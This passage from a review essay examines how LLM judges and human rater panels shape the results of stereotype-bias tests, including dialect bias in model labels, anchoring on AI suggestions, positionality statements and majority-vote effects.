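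Le Jeune and colleagues declined to label harm because their labels would have introduced "our own biases and cultural priors". This avoids the circularity of approving a judge because it agrees with them. They still influenced the test by choosing the 19 traits (which they describe as Western-centric), the definition of a harmful stereotype, the median of 4 that counts as harmful, and the panel.

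All the raters lived in the UK and 90% were white, although the stories were in languages that included Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian. The team argues that raters from many countries would have disagreed and diluted the results. It accepts that the British raters probably missed some harms that only local people would recognise, so it treats its counts as lower bounds. But outsiders can also see harm where local people see none. The British raters gave an average harm score of 4.29 to the association between living in a city and having no children, higher than the 4.17 they gave to the association between being Christian and having only a basic education. People in Milan or Shanghai might find the link between city life and having no children unremarkable.

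The raters saw only the pair of traits, without the stories or the language they came from. This matters for a word like "Christian", which describes most people in Italy but a small minority in India. The researchers suspect that models writing in English associate the word with working-class immigrants from Latin America. A British rater who read "Christian" and "basic education" couldn't know which Christians the models had written about. A fairer test would have speakers of each language rate the associations from stories in that language. The team has released its rating software so that others can do this.

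### Whose judgements models match

Other researchers study which groups of raters a model agrees with when it isn't told whose view to take. *NLPositionality* (2023) compared labels from datasets and models, including GPT-4, with labels from people of different backgrounds. The labels covered hate speech and whether behaviour is socially acceptable. *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection* (Draetta, Lo and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as strong agreement with people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

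Later studies contradicted one another. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) describes two teams that used the POPQUORN ratings. One found that models agreed most with white people and women, while the other found no special agreement with women. *NLPositionality*, which used different ratings, had found the closest match on offensiveness with Asian Americans.

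To see which patterns hold in general, Alipour and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets with about 220,000 ratings. The only difference between groups that appeared in all five was that the models' labels correlated less with Black raters' average ratings than with white raters'. Group size may explain part of this difference, as in the original POPQUORN study, because white raters supplied most of the ratings in every dataset.

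A rater's race and gender explained very little of whether a model gave the same label as that rater (about 1.5% on the study's measure). Adding the item's difficulty, the rater's general severity and how close the rater was to their own group's average raised this to about 21%. Some of that increase is expected, because a model that usually gives typical answers will match typical raters.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, tested with three prompts on four sets of ratings of toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. How much the raters disagreed about an item was by far the best predictor of whether a model's rating matched a given rater's. The choice of model and prompt also mattered more than the rater's demographic traits. The models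 agreed more with white raters about offensiveness in POPQUORN, but less with them about toxicity in the *NLPositionality* data. The researchers conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

That conclusion is too strong. Disagreement predicts a mismatch partly because of simple arithmetic. If ten raters split five to five, no single label can match more than half of them, whatever their backgrounds. Brown and colleagues also merged all raters who weren't white into one group. The averages for Black and Hispanic raters in POPQUORN differed, so a model could be too lenient for one group and too harsh for another without showing a large gap for the merged group. Their results do show that the models they tested didn't consistently favour any group across datasets, though newer models have since replaced all of them.

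### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Researchers who can't recruit enough raters from a group sometimes tell a model to answer as a member of that group. Draetta and colleagues tested this on the larger set of posts from *Annotators with Attitudes*. They told five small models (DeepSeek 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 7B, all since superseded) to judge posts as, for example, a Black woman with liberal views. They tried every combination of gender, race and politics and compared the answers with 3,094 individual ratings. The models' labels and explanations hardly changed, and their accuracy didn't consistently improve. The models also tended to label too many posts offensive, often because they couldn't tell a friendly or reclaimed use of a word from an insult.

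Larger models may do better, but single traits explain so little of raters' disagreement, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues found, that even a model that imitated every group perfectly would predict individual raters only slightly better. Adding detail to the prompt isn't a reliable solution, since *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that extra attributes can reduce agreement between models and people.

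Prompts about groups can recover some information about averages, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues found for the population as a whole. Draetta and colleagues report that an earlier study by Beck and others found such prompts can also help identify ambiguous items. If a model's label changes when the prompt says "man" instead of "woman", people may well disagree about the item too.

The variety of opinion within a group is harder to recover. Suppose 60% of women find a joke offensive, and a model answering as a woman calls it offensive 98 times out of 100. It matches the majority but rarely gives the view of the other 40%. Brown and colleagues cite research in which models imitating people's political opinions gave answers that varied much less than real people's, and other work in which models relied on stereotypes of the people they were imitating. This reliance is especially awkward in a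 test for stereotypes, because the researchers would be using the model's stereotype of women to decide which statements about women are stereotypes.

A good test would compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of real ratings from the same group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) does this, but has to leave out groups with too few ratings for a stable comparison. These are often the groups for which researchers most want a substitute for human raters, but they can't check a substitute without real ratings.

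### The apparent race of the writer

A judge can also treat groups differently in the texts it labels. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) collected about four million labels from 19 models in two experiments. One varied the names of people described in 211 short biographies. The other varied the apparent race of the writer by presenting the same 35 texts in both standard American English and African American English, with the latter versions using features such as "ain't" or leaving out "is".

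On average, models were 77 percentage points less likely to call a text professional in tone when it was written in African American English, and 69 points less likely to attribute it to an educated speaker. All 19 models were more likely to label these texts angry (by 15 points on average), and 18 were more likely to label them toxic (by 9 points). The experiment did not include equally informal writing by other Americans, so informality rather than race may explain some of the gap in professional tone. Informality is a less convincing explanation for the gaps in anger and toxicity, since the content was the same.

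Names had much smaller effects. Eighteen of the 19 models labelled people with Black names aggressive more often than people with white names, but the difference averaged 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant for only one model. All 19 rated people with Black or Arab names as more suitable to hire. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the best-known form of discrimination by name. But the same models rated people who wrote in African American English as less suitable to hire, so an auditor who changed only the names on applications would miss the bias against this dialect.

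Comparing a judge with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal the problem either. Suppose 20 of 150 texts are in African American English, and the judge calls about 20% of all the texts toxic. The standard error of the difference between the dialects is √(0.16/20 + 0.16/130) ≈ 0.1, or 10 points, which is more than the 9-point gap in toxicity. The human raters may also share the judge's prejudice, as conservative raters in the study by Sap and colleagues seemed to. Writing each text in both dialects is a better check, because the judge should give both versions the same toxicity label, whatever the right label is.

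Törnberg and Le Jeune and colleagues tested models from many of the same companies:

| Company | Le Jeune and colleagues | Törnberg |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
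| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus, Flash and 27B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, Small 4 | Mistral Large |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Grok-3-mini |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Zhipu | GLM 5 | GLM-4.5-Air |
| Moonshot, MiniMax | Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 | None |
| Meta | None | Llama 4 Maverick |

Most of these companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. But the gaps in professional tone and anger were in the same direction in every model from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so a newer release alone is not a good reason to expect them to disappear.

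### Summaries of life stories

Researchers also use models to condense interviews before anyone interprets them. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, studied what this changes, using 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. The interviews were confidential, so the team used three small models that could run on its own computers: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are all old now.

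Subbiah and colleagues measured how the wording of the models' summaries differed from that of the interviews, then told the models each person's race and gender to see whether the themes changed. When given this information, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or growth among Black men's values. The researchers call the resulting profile of each model a "positionality portrait". Such a profile can be useful even if models don't have positions, and the researchers propose publishing one when a model is used to interpret interviews.

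Three psychology researchers, two of them undergraduates, also read eight of the interviews and judged the summaries. Depending on the model, they reported racial stereotypes in 8% to 21% of their ratings of summaries about Black people, and in none of their ratings of summaries about white people. One summary turned a Black interviewee's account of few good experiences with white people into "hatred for white people". Others left out a brother's death and a woman's account of being molested as a child.

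These omissions are the strongest evidence in the study, because anyone with access to the interviews can check them. The numerical comparisons are less reliable, because only four of the eight people were Black and the readers' kappa averaged 0.44. The readers and the automatic measures also disagreed in places. All three models made Black men sound warmer according to the word measure, but for two of the models the readers rated summaries about Black people as less warm than those about white people. A rater who saw only the summary about "hatred", however careful, would have been judging something the interviewee hadn't said.

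### Raters who see the model's label first

Some researchers try to combine a model's speed with human judgement by having raters review its labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels, using 410 raters. The raters read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about COVID vaccines in New York, and chose the themes that applied. Some worked without help, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, both now old.

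Without suggestions, the majority of a five-person panel chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When panels saw the suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the shift. With the suggested labels already highlighted, panels unanimously chose 38% of them, compared with 8% without suggestions. Raters felt more confident with suggestions but didn't work faster.

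The shift changed the apparent findings. Unaided panels labelled 4 of 200 excerpts as showing that people had based their vaccine decisions on data, while panels that saw GPT-4's suggestions labelled 19 that way. The shift also made GPT-4 appear more accurate, since it scored 0.47 out of 1 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. If a team validated a judge against raters who had seen the judge's suggestions, it would see higher agreement among the raters and between the raters and the judge, even if the judge were wrong.

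Some of the changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion can point out something a rater missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their writers, a model correctly marked "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker after human raters had overlooked it. People also seem less likely to accept a model's mistakes when the answer can be checked. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked a model's labels for tables of emissions data showed only a weak tendency to leave its mistakes uncorrected. Those who disliked AI made more corrections, some of them wrong, but were more accurate overall.

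Judgements of bias are more like the vaccine themes than the emissions tables, because several answers may be reasonable. If raters first saw labels from models like those in *StereoTales*, they might become harsher about gender and more lenient about income without noticing. *WhoSaidIt* avoids this by showing the model's label only after the rater has made a first judgement. A team that keeps both the first and the revised label can also see how much the model's label changed each rater's judgement. Kumar and colleagues write that two authors labelled the 150 replies independently, but not whether they did so before seeing the judge's verdicts.

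## Positionality statements: what authors disclose and what readers make of them

In the study by Kumar and colleagues, two authors checked a model judge against their own labels. Readers of such a study may want to know who those authors are and what they are likely to miss. Some researchers address this in a positionality statement, usually a paragraph in the method section or at the end of the paper. Reviews in several fields have found that authors tend to describe who they are without explaining how that affected the research.

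### From anthropology to computing

Anthropologists started writing positionality statements in the 1970s, according to Gani and Khan's *Positionality Statements as a Function of Coloniality* (2024). The practice later spread to other social sciences, including international relations, their own field. Gani and Khan find that supporters give it four purposes: to make research more accurate by accounting for the author's biases, to hold the author responsible, to reduce imbalances of power, and to include more than one voice. They see a tension between supporters' rejection of neutral knowledge and their apparent hope that admitting a bias will bring them closer to objectivity. Two supporters explicitly tie the practice to strong objectivity.

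Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, adopted positionality statements earlier than software engineers did. Crabtree (2026), in *Author's response to commentaries on H is for Human*, describes how much the field's expectations have changed. A 1992 paper on ethnography that recently won an award for its lasting impact has no methodology section. Early methodology sections, where they existed, amounted to "we went there, we did that, we found this".

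Research on AI fairness followed. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues, 2023) called for impact statements in all work on responsible AI. In 2024 the organisers of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, recommended positionality statements to authors. *Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) reports that their use at the conference then rose sharply. The current author guide (ACM FAccT, 2026) makes positionality statements optional but requires every paper to include a statement on generative AI use.

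FAccT's reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, so authors must leave out any positionality statement that might identify them until the paper is accepted. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety research, is leaving its statement for the final version for this reason. It does name the language models that classified the papers it covers, the model that checked them, and the one that helped with the writing. Readers of the anonymous version therefore learn more about the models than about the people who wrote the classification rules.

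This arrangement protects authors from prejudiced reviewers, but it also means that reviewers, who are best placed to demand changes, can't read the statement. If a team's background led it to leave out a group, reviewers will have to notice the omission without that information.

### How many papers have a statement

De Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024), in *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, searched 131 studies of diversity in software engineering, a subject where one would expect authors to mention their own position. Neither "positionality" nor "reflexivity" appeared in any of them. One paper had an explicit "position statement". Its authors said their team included Black women with long experience of research on Black women in computing, but didn't discuss how this closeness to the subject might bias them. Four other papers mentioned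 the authors' position indirectly. In one, the authors noted that two women and two men had interpreted the answers to a survey about gender.

The studies date from May 2020 or earlier, so the count can't show what software engineers do now. De Sousa and colleagues also wrote to the studies' authors and received 21 replies from 285 working addresses. Several respondents said they relied on diverse teams instead of statements, and one complained that anonymous review made statements difficult. People who already knew the term were probably more likely to reply.

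Positionality statements are uncommon even in a journal devoted to qualitative research. In *Insider/Outsider Dynamics*, Strunela and Cordoba examined 206 research articles published in *Qualitative Research in Psychology* between 2004 and 2023. They found statements in 38 (18%), and reflection on what the author's position meant for the research in only 17 (8%). Their count may be low because they looked for authors who placed themselves inside or outside the group they studied, so an author who described only a theoretical commitment might not have counted.

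In the 17 reflections, authors who belonged to the group they studied presented this as a qualification, saying they understood its members and could win their trust. Authors who didn't belong presented themselves as caring, alert or non-judgemental. Both kinds of claim can be true, but if authors present every position as a qualification, readers learn little about what a particular study may have missed.

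*Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) reviewed 88 papers and found that 23% reported the authors' positionality, typically by mentioning that at least one author belonged to the group under study. Few authors discussed not belonging to the group, and most of the papers did not explain how the authors' identities might have affected the work.

Two later reviews suggest that this problem has persisted even as positionality statements have become more common. In *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, Singh, Dechant and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 years of papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and surveyed 75 researchers. They conclude that authors seldom discuss how their position influenced the research, and that many people regard the statements as box-ticking. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas read every statement published at FAccT from 2018 to 2024. They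 praise some as thoughtful, but found that others also disclosed authors' backgrounds without discussing their influence on the research. They also found a notable lack of reflection on how working for a technology company might affect an author's research. Some authors cited their identity to excuse their choice of method.

### Six recent statements

The following six statements come from papers published in 2025 and 2026. Only two are about AI, one on fairness and one on social uses, and the rest come from neighbouring parts of computing. They illustrate different types of statement but can't show how common each type is.

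Some positionality statements mainly list the researchers' backgrounds. In *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research* (2026), two researchers give their countries (Germany and the Netherlands) and their fields, then add that their diverse perspectives informed the framing and analysis, without explaining how. The same paragraph is far more specific about their use of AI, naming three models, the tasks they were used for, and the decisions that people made without AI.

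Other authors explain how their background shaped their paper. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) argues that researchers should value deploying a system in underserved communities above inventing a new algorithm. Its authors say they came to this view while trying to deploy their own systems, and that those attempts shaped the paper's list of obstacles. They don't mention gender, race or nationality, but readers learn where the list came from and might reasonably ask whether other teams met different obstacles. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) includes a smaller disclosure of this kind. Its authors say they have wondered whether author lists gave a fair account of who did what, which explains their interest in the subject.

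*Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) includes a positionality statement in which the authors describe a privileged Western academic background in computer science and the arts. They say they chose to study fairness to individuals, rather than to groups, partly because they can't assume they know all the relevant or marginalised groups. Because the statement links their background to their method, readers can dispute the reasoning. They could argue, for example, that researchers who don't know the relevant groups should find people who do. The statement explains why the authors preferred fairness to individuals, but they still need a separate argument that it is the better idea of fairness.

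The remaining two papers describe steps that their authors took. *Responsible Trauma Research* (2026) studies therapy in virtual reality. Its data include accounts by the system's developer and two therapists who used it, all of whom are also authors. The team added three outside authors, one of whom worked on the analysis but had not taken part in the therapy. The developer and therapists still influenced the paper, and readers know where they did so.

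*Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) opens its positionality statement by identifying the researchers as four women, one white and three from minoritised racial groups. The rest of the statement describes how they limited individual bias. Two of them selected papers independently, and a third settled disagreements. These are good precautions, but researchers of any background could take them, so it isn't clear how they relate to the disclosure of gender and race.

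### Rewriting a weak statement

Suppose three researchers label 400 sentences for stereotypes and end their paper with this invented statement:

> We are two men and one woman with backgrounds in computer science, and we live in India. We recognise that our perspectives have shaped this work.

A more useful version might be:

> All three of us grew up in large cities, and we wrote the labelling rules ourselves. In our first round, we treated jokes about village accents as harmless. We then asked six people from rural districts to label the 60 sentences about villagers, and they marked 14 as stereotypes that we had not. We publish both sets of labels. None of the nine labellers has experienced caste discrimination, so we are least confident in our labels for the 35 sentences about caste.

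The second version drops the authors' genders and adds a fact about their upbringing that a standard form might not have covered. A reader can look up the 14 sentences and decide which group to agree with, and knows which 35 to have relabelled first. The statement also can't be added at the last minute, because it reports work that the authors had to do while they were still labelling.

### Arguments for and against

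Olteanu and colleagues observe that researchers who study harm from AI often take their own work to be harmless. Like everyone else's, that work depends on assumptions that come from the researchers' values, training and experience. A positionality statement helps readers see where an author's view may differ from other people's, and helps the author anticipate what the work might overlook. Olteanu and colleagues let authors describe any part of their outlook that helps the reader, and don't ask for demographic details. Authors who think their worldview had no effect can say so, since that is also a position.

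In their own statement, which they call an imperfect example, the lead author discloses that she has studied how unstated values shape research, and another author that he has spent years trying to bring research communities together. These disclosures explain why they care about the subject. But the statement doesn't mention that two of the four authors work for Microsoft, which readers can see only from the affiliations under the title. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas later found the same gap at FAccT.

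Pownall and Cordoba, in *positionality statements are relevant for all research*, extend the case to statistical work, where apparent neutrality can hide the researcher's role. They argue that decisions about samples, categories and comparisons are never socially neutral. One example is the use of only two gender categories, men and women, in many studies of AI bias.

Savolainen, Casey and colleagues (2023) make the most direct attack in *Positionality and Its Problems*, arguing that scholars should avoid positionality statements altogether. They first object that nobody can write a credible one, because the position that limits the research also limits how well its author can see its flaws. For example, researchers who have never thought of village accents as a sensitive subject can't disclose that they mishandled them.

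This objection is weak when a statement reports a plain fact, such as that the developer of a therapy helped to evaluate it, because reporting that takes no self-knowledge. It is much stronger when authors say that a privileged education led them to prefer a certain idea of fairness, because people can easily be wrong about such influences. This is awkward for supporters, because reviewers of the practice find the plain facts uninformative and keep asking how backgrounds are linked to choices. Steps that authors take in response avoid this problem, since readers can compare two sets of labels whatever the authors believe about themselves.

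Savolainen and colleagues also consider statements unnecessary. Science reduces bias, in their view, through open methods and competition between scholars, and the biography of any one scholar hardly matters. The feminist philosophers' reply is that competition can't expose an assumption that all the competitors share. But it doesn't follow that statements can. For Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues' *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), researchers measured how far FAccT's research was Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic by analysing 416 papers from 2018 to 2022, before statements became common there. (Their own statement is mostly a list: four men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, working in the UK.)

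The evidence from raters strengthens this objection. If gender and race barely help to predict how an individual will label an item, a reader who learns that two of a paper's authors are women can't tell in which direction, or by how much, to correct for that. Whether researchers' politics change their findings is also unsettled. *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026), an article in the journal *Theory & Psychology*, criticises the assumptions behind disclosing personal characteristics. Supporters can reply that a statement may cover training, methods and commitments, which plausibly matter more. That is true, but authors could describe and defend those in the method section.

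Crabtree wants researchers to explain in practical terms how they worked with participants to reach their findings, and he warns that writing about oneself can get in the way of understanding other people. For a bias test, this would mean reporting who wrote the items, who set the threshold and what the raters were told beforehand. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* distinguishes positionality statements, which mainly help readers understand and assess the research, from contribution statements, which record who did what. A team could combine the two by reporting, for example, that the author who grew up in a village wrote the items about villagers, which is more informative than either fact alone.

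The third objection from Savolainen and colleagues is that asking scholars to disclose things about themselves undermines the practices that keep research impartial. Anonymous review is one such practice. FAccT's rule largely protects it by withholding the statement until reviewers have decided, but the rule doesn't stop readers of the published paper from treating the authors' identities as a reason to believe or dismiss the results.

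Gani and Khan support reflexivity when it leads researchers to change what they do, and they distance themselves from critics of positionality statements who defend neutral science. They object to the public declaration of privilege. They draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who held that people use speech to act as well as to describe. On this view, a white scholar who announces a privileged position also reminds everyone of it. The announcement can relieve the scholar's guilt and earn them a reputation for honesty, and it leaves them with more authority than before, while colleagues of colour, especially women, hear the old ranking repeated.

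Gani and Khan draw on theory, their own experience and that of other scholars of colour, including the warm response of an audience of mostly women of colour at a conference in 2019. This is good evidence that some people experience statements in this way, but it can't show how often they do. In the review of privacy research, authors rarely discussed their own privilege and typically disclosed that they belonged to the marginalised group. The confessions of privilege that Gani and Khan describe may therefore be less common in computing than in international relations. Their criticism also applies less to a statement like the rewritten one above, in which city-dwellers report that villagers corrected them, though Gani and Khan might still object if the city-dwellers got all the credit for the paper.

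Disclosure can also harm authors. Olteanu and colleagues accept that it may affect how others judge an author's work, that a rare combination of details can identify someone during anonymous review, and that readers may treat one author as the representative of a whole group. Authors can also suffer from seeming not to belong to a group. For *'Ugh, it's a difficult topic'*, Poole and Todd-Diaz surveyed 213 researchers in information and library science. The respondents valued positionality but were deeply ambivalent about statements, and named 10 strengths and 12 weaknesses. Poole and Todd-Diaz cite a 2024 comment by Oswald, who argues that statements shouldn't force authors to "out" themselves.

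The usual reply is that disclosure is voluntary. The University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* encourages but doesn't require scholars to disclose their identities, and Singh and colleagues would let authors decide what to include. However, Pownall and Cordoba report that some journals now require a statement. Once statements are customary, even voluntary ones can put pressure on people. If most gay researchers who study homophobia mention that they are gay, readers will draw conclusions about those who don't. The rewritten statement has the same problem, because an author who had experienced caste discrimination could not honestly have signed its last sentence and might not have wanted to explain why.

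Karhulahti takes a middle position in *Positionality statements in science* (2024), arguing that statements can be useful in many fields and research designs "when they are used knowingly". An author would then have to decide whether a statement adds anything to the particular study. For a test of stereotypes, a sensible rule might be to disclose a fact only if it bears on a choice that a reader could question, and to omit it if it would fit equally well in any other paper by the same team.

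### How readers react

No published experiment appears to have tested positionality statements themselves, for example by giving readers the same paper with and without one. *When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021) provides the closest evidence, from two online experiments with 621 people in total. In the first, 314 Germans read a short research proposal by a fictional Dr. Lohr on how people treat queer employees at work. Each participant read one of two randomly assigned versions, in which Dr. Lohr mentioned either being homosexual, and so personally affected by the research, or not being homosexual. Participants then rated Dr. Lohr's trustworthiness and the credibility of the future findings, both on scales from 1 to 6, and answered questions about their own attitudes to LGBTQ issues.

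On average, participants trusted the affected researcher slightly more (4.92 against 4.66), but didn't expect the findings to be significantly more credible. Responses differed according to participants' attitudes, which the averages don't show. The second experiment, with 307 people, changed the topic to attitudes to vegans and described Dr. Lohr as either vegan or not. It found no significant overall difference, but a clearer split by attitude.

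The table gives the effect of being personally affected, in standard deviations, for readers whose attitude was one standard deviation above or below the average. (The researchers coded the two versions as −1 and 1, so the gap between them is twice the published coefficient.)

| Topic and rating | Readers with favourable attitudes | Readers with less favourable attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Queer employees: trustworthiness | +0.68 | −0.06 |
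| Queer employees: credibility | +0.50 | −0.36 |
| Vegans: trustworthiness | +0.52 | −0.38 |
| Vegans: credibility | +0.36 | −0.64 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the −0.06. The less favourable readers were hardly hostile. In the first experiment, a reader one standard deviation below average still scored 3.9 out of 6 for support of LGBTQ issues. Hostile readers might react more strongly, but the sample had too few of them to tell. In the second experiment, the split extended to opinions of the whole field, and sceptical readers thought worse of research on veganism in general after encountering one vegan researcher.

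Dr. Lohr's disclosure is much like the weakest kind of positionality statement, which gives a single fact about identity without saying what difference it made. Readers apparently inferred the rest from what they already thought of the group. This supports the worry of Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas that disclosure without discussion invites readers to guess an author's views from stereotypes.

Still, the experiments don't test the choice that matters most to an author, whether to disclose anything, because Dr. Lohr disclosed something in both versions. The participants were mostly students and graduates from the general public, not reviewers or researchers, and they read a proposal without results. Altenmüller and colleagues also excluded 98 people across the two experiments who misremembered whether Dr. Lohr was affected. Readers who skim past a statement would presumably react less to it.

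To test how positionality statements affect readers, experimenters could show researchers one of four versions of a paper on stereotype labels. One version would have no statement, one would list the authors' identities, one would explain how their background affected a choice in the study, and one would describe a step they took in response. About 175 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two versions. The experimenters could plant a flaw in the paper, such as labelling rules that overlook insults about caste, and count how many readers of each version find it. Asking only how much readers trust the paper would not be enough, since a statement could raise trust in bad labels as easily as in good ones.

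## Whether to standardise judgements or report their variation

A positionality statement can help readers see who made the choices in a study, but researchers still have to decide what to do when their raters disagree. They can train raters until nearly everyone applies the same rule, or collect raters' own opinions and publish the differences. Each approach suits some parts of a bias test better than others.

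### One rule or many opinions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, researchers set out one belief about, for example, what counts as hate speech, and raters apply it even if they disagree. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they object to datasets that follow neither, because the labels don't apply a rule consistently or represent the range of opinion in any group.

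They tested the difference by having 60 raters label the same 200 Twitter posts. Twenty raters, chosen at random, answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another 20 received detailed guidelines and answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The last 20 answered that second question with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
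|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not improve agreement, and the people who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own opinions. A team that adds a brief definition to its instructions is probably wrong to assume that everyone is applying it.

The case for prescriptive labelling is strongest when labels have consequences. Suppose a company deletes a post because two of three raters disliked it, then keeps an identical post the next day because it went to different raters. The first user has a fair complaint, and a written rule would prevent it. People can also read a written rule and object to a particular line, which they can't do with raters' private opinions. Under a written rule, disagreement between raters is also useful, because it means either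 that a rater misread the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Research teams that apply the same rule can also compare their scores.

But somebody has to choose the rule, and raters who all follow a bad one, such as that all jokes about village accents are harmless, could still reach a high kappa. Guidelines also can't cover every case, however long they are. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators used guidelines that ran to 300 pages in 2021.

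Researchers cannot count on expertise to supply the common standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated a system's answers on several qualities. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts agreed least on the items with the highest stakes, boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which bear directly on safety. Their disagreement followed differences between their clinical frameworks. A shared rule might have reduced it, but whoever wrote the rule would have had to favour one framework over the others.

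### The case against a single label

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, make the fullest case for keeping disagreement. They reviewed 346 papers that dealt substantially with how people or models label data, selected from almost 31,000 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that researchers manufacture "ground truth", the set of labels they treat as correct, through their choices of raters, categories and voting rules, and that majority votes can erase the views of minority groups.

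One study they cite trained a model to predict how juries of different composition would judge online comments. Changing the jury altered 14% of the decisions about toxicity, which is a lot for a company that handles millions of comments, but the other 86% stayed the same. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a comparison of ways to combine ratings, similarly found that the choice of method hardly mattered where raters largely agreed and made the most difference where they often disagreed.

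Munir and colleagues go too far when they argue in their review that researchers can achieve high agreement only by eliminating the raters or labels that diverge. If half the raters take "biased" to mean inaccurate and the other half take it to mean insulting, a clearer question can bring their labels together without excluding anyone. Munir and colleagues also go too far in concluding that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. Voting favours whichever view is most common on the panel, and *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 60% of American crowdworkers are women.

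The review treats disagreement as a valuable signal, but some of it comes from mistakes. Röttger and colleagues regard this as a central difficulty of descriptive labelling, since a dataset with no correct answers gives researchers no simple way to tell a mistake from a minority opinion. One remedy that Munir and colleagues favour is for raters to explain their labels to one another. Like the meetings in the study by Tomar and colleagues, these discussions bring back some of the standardisation that the review criticises. A team could keep the labels from before and after the discussion so that readers could see who changed their mind.

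Perspectivism has also produced methods for training models. Suppose two of three Moroccan raters call a comment sexist. A conventional model learns the majority label, "sexist". A model trained on "soft" labels learns the two-to-one split, and a perspectivist model learns to predict each rater's answer separately, which preserves who disagreed. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained Arabic models in all three ways. With soft labels, the models' predictions matched the raters' judgements more closely on disputed comments but less closely on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor the perspectivist method reliably identified which comments people would dispute. A model may therefore not learn much from the disagreement kept in a dataset.

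### Two models and two panels

An invented example shows how the choice of panel can decide a test. Suppose 70% of people in group A and 40% in group B call an item a stereotype. If three raters answer independently and the majority decides, a panel drawn entirely from A flags the item with a probability of

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

A panel drawn entirely from B flags it with a probability of

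0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 ≈ 0.35

Majority voting thus turns a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups into one of 43 points between the panels.

Suppose model X writes 40 items like this one, and model Y writes 40 items with the rates reversed, so that 40% of A and 70% of B call each one a stereotype. The table gives the average number of items each kind of panel would flag.

| Who judges each item | Model X | Model Y |
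|---|---|---|
| One rater from A | 28 | 16 |
| One rater from B | 16 | 28 |
| Majority of three from A | 31 | 14 |
| Majority of two from A and one from B | 26 | 20 |
| Majority of one from A and two from B | 20 | 26 |
| Majority of three from B | 14 | 31 |

Model Y looks less biased to a panel from group A, and model X looks less biased to a panel from group B. Neither panel has made a mistake, and both could report the same level of agreement among their raters. A three-person panel can't contain equal numbers from two groups, so whoever recruits the third rater decides which model is rated less biased.

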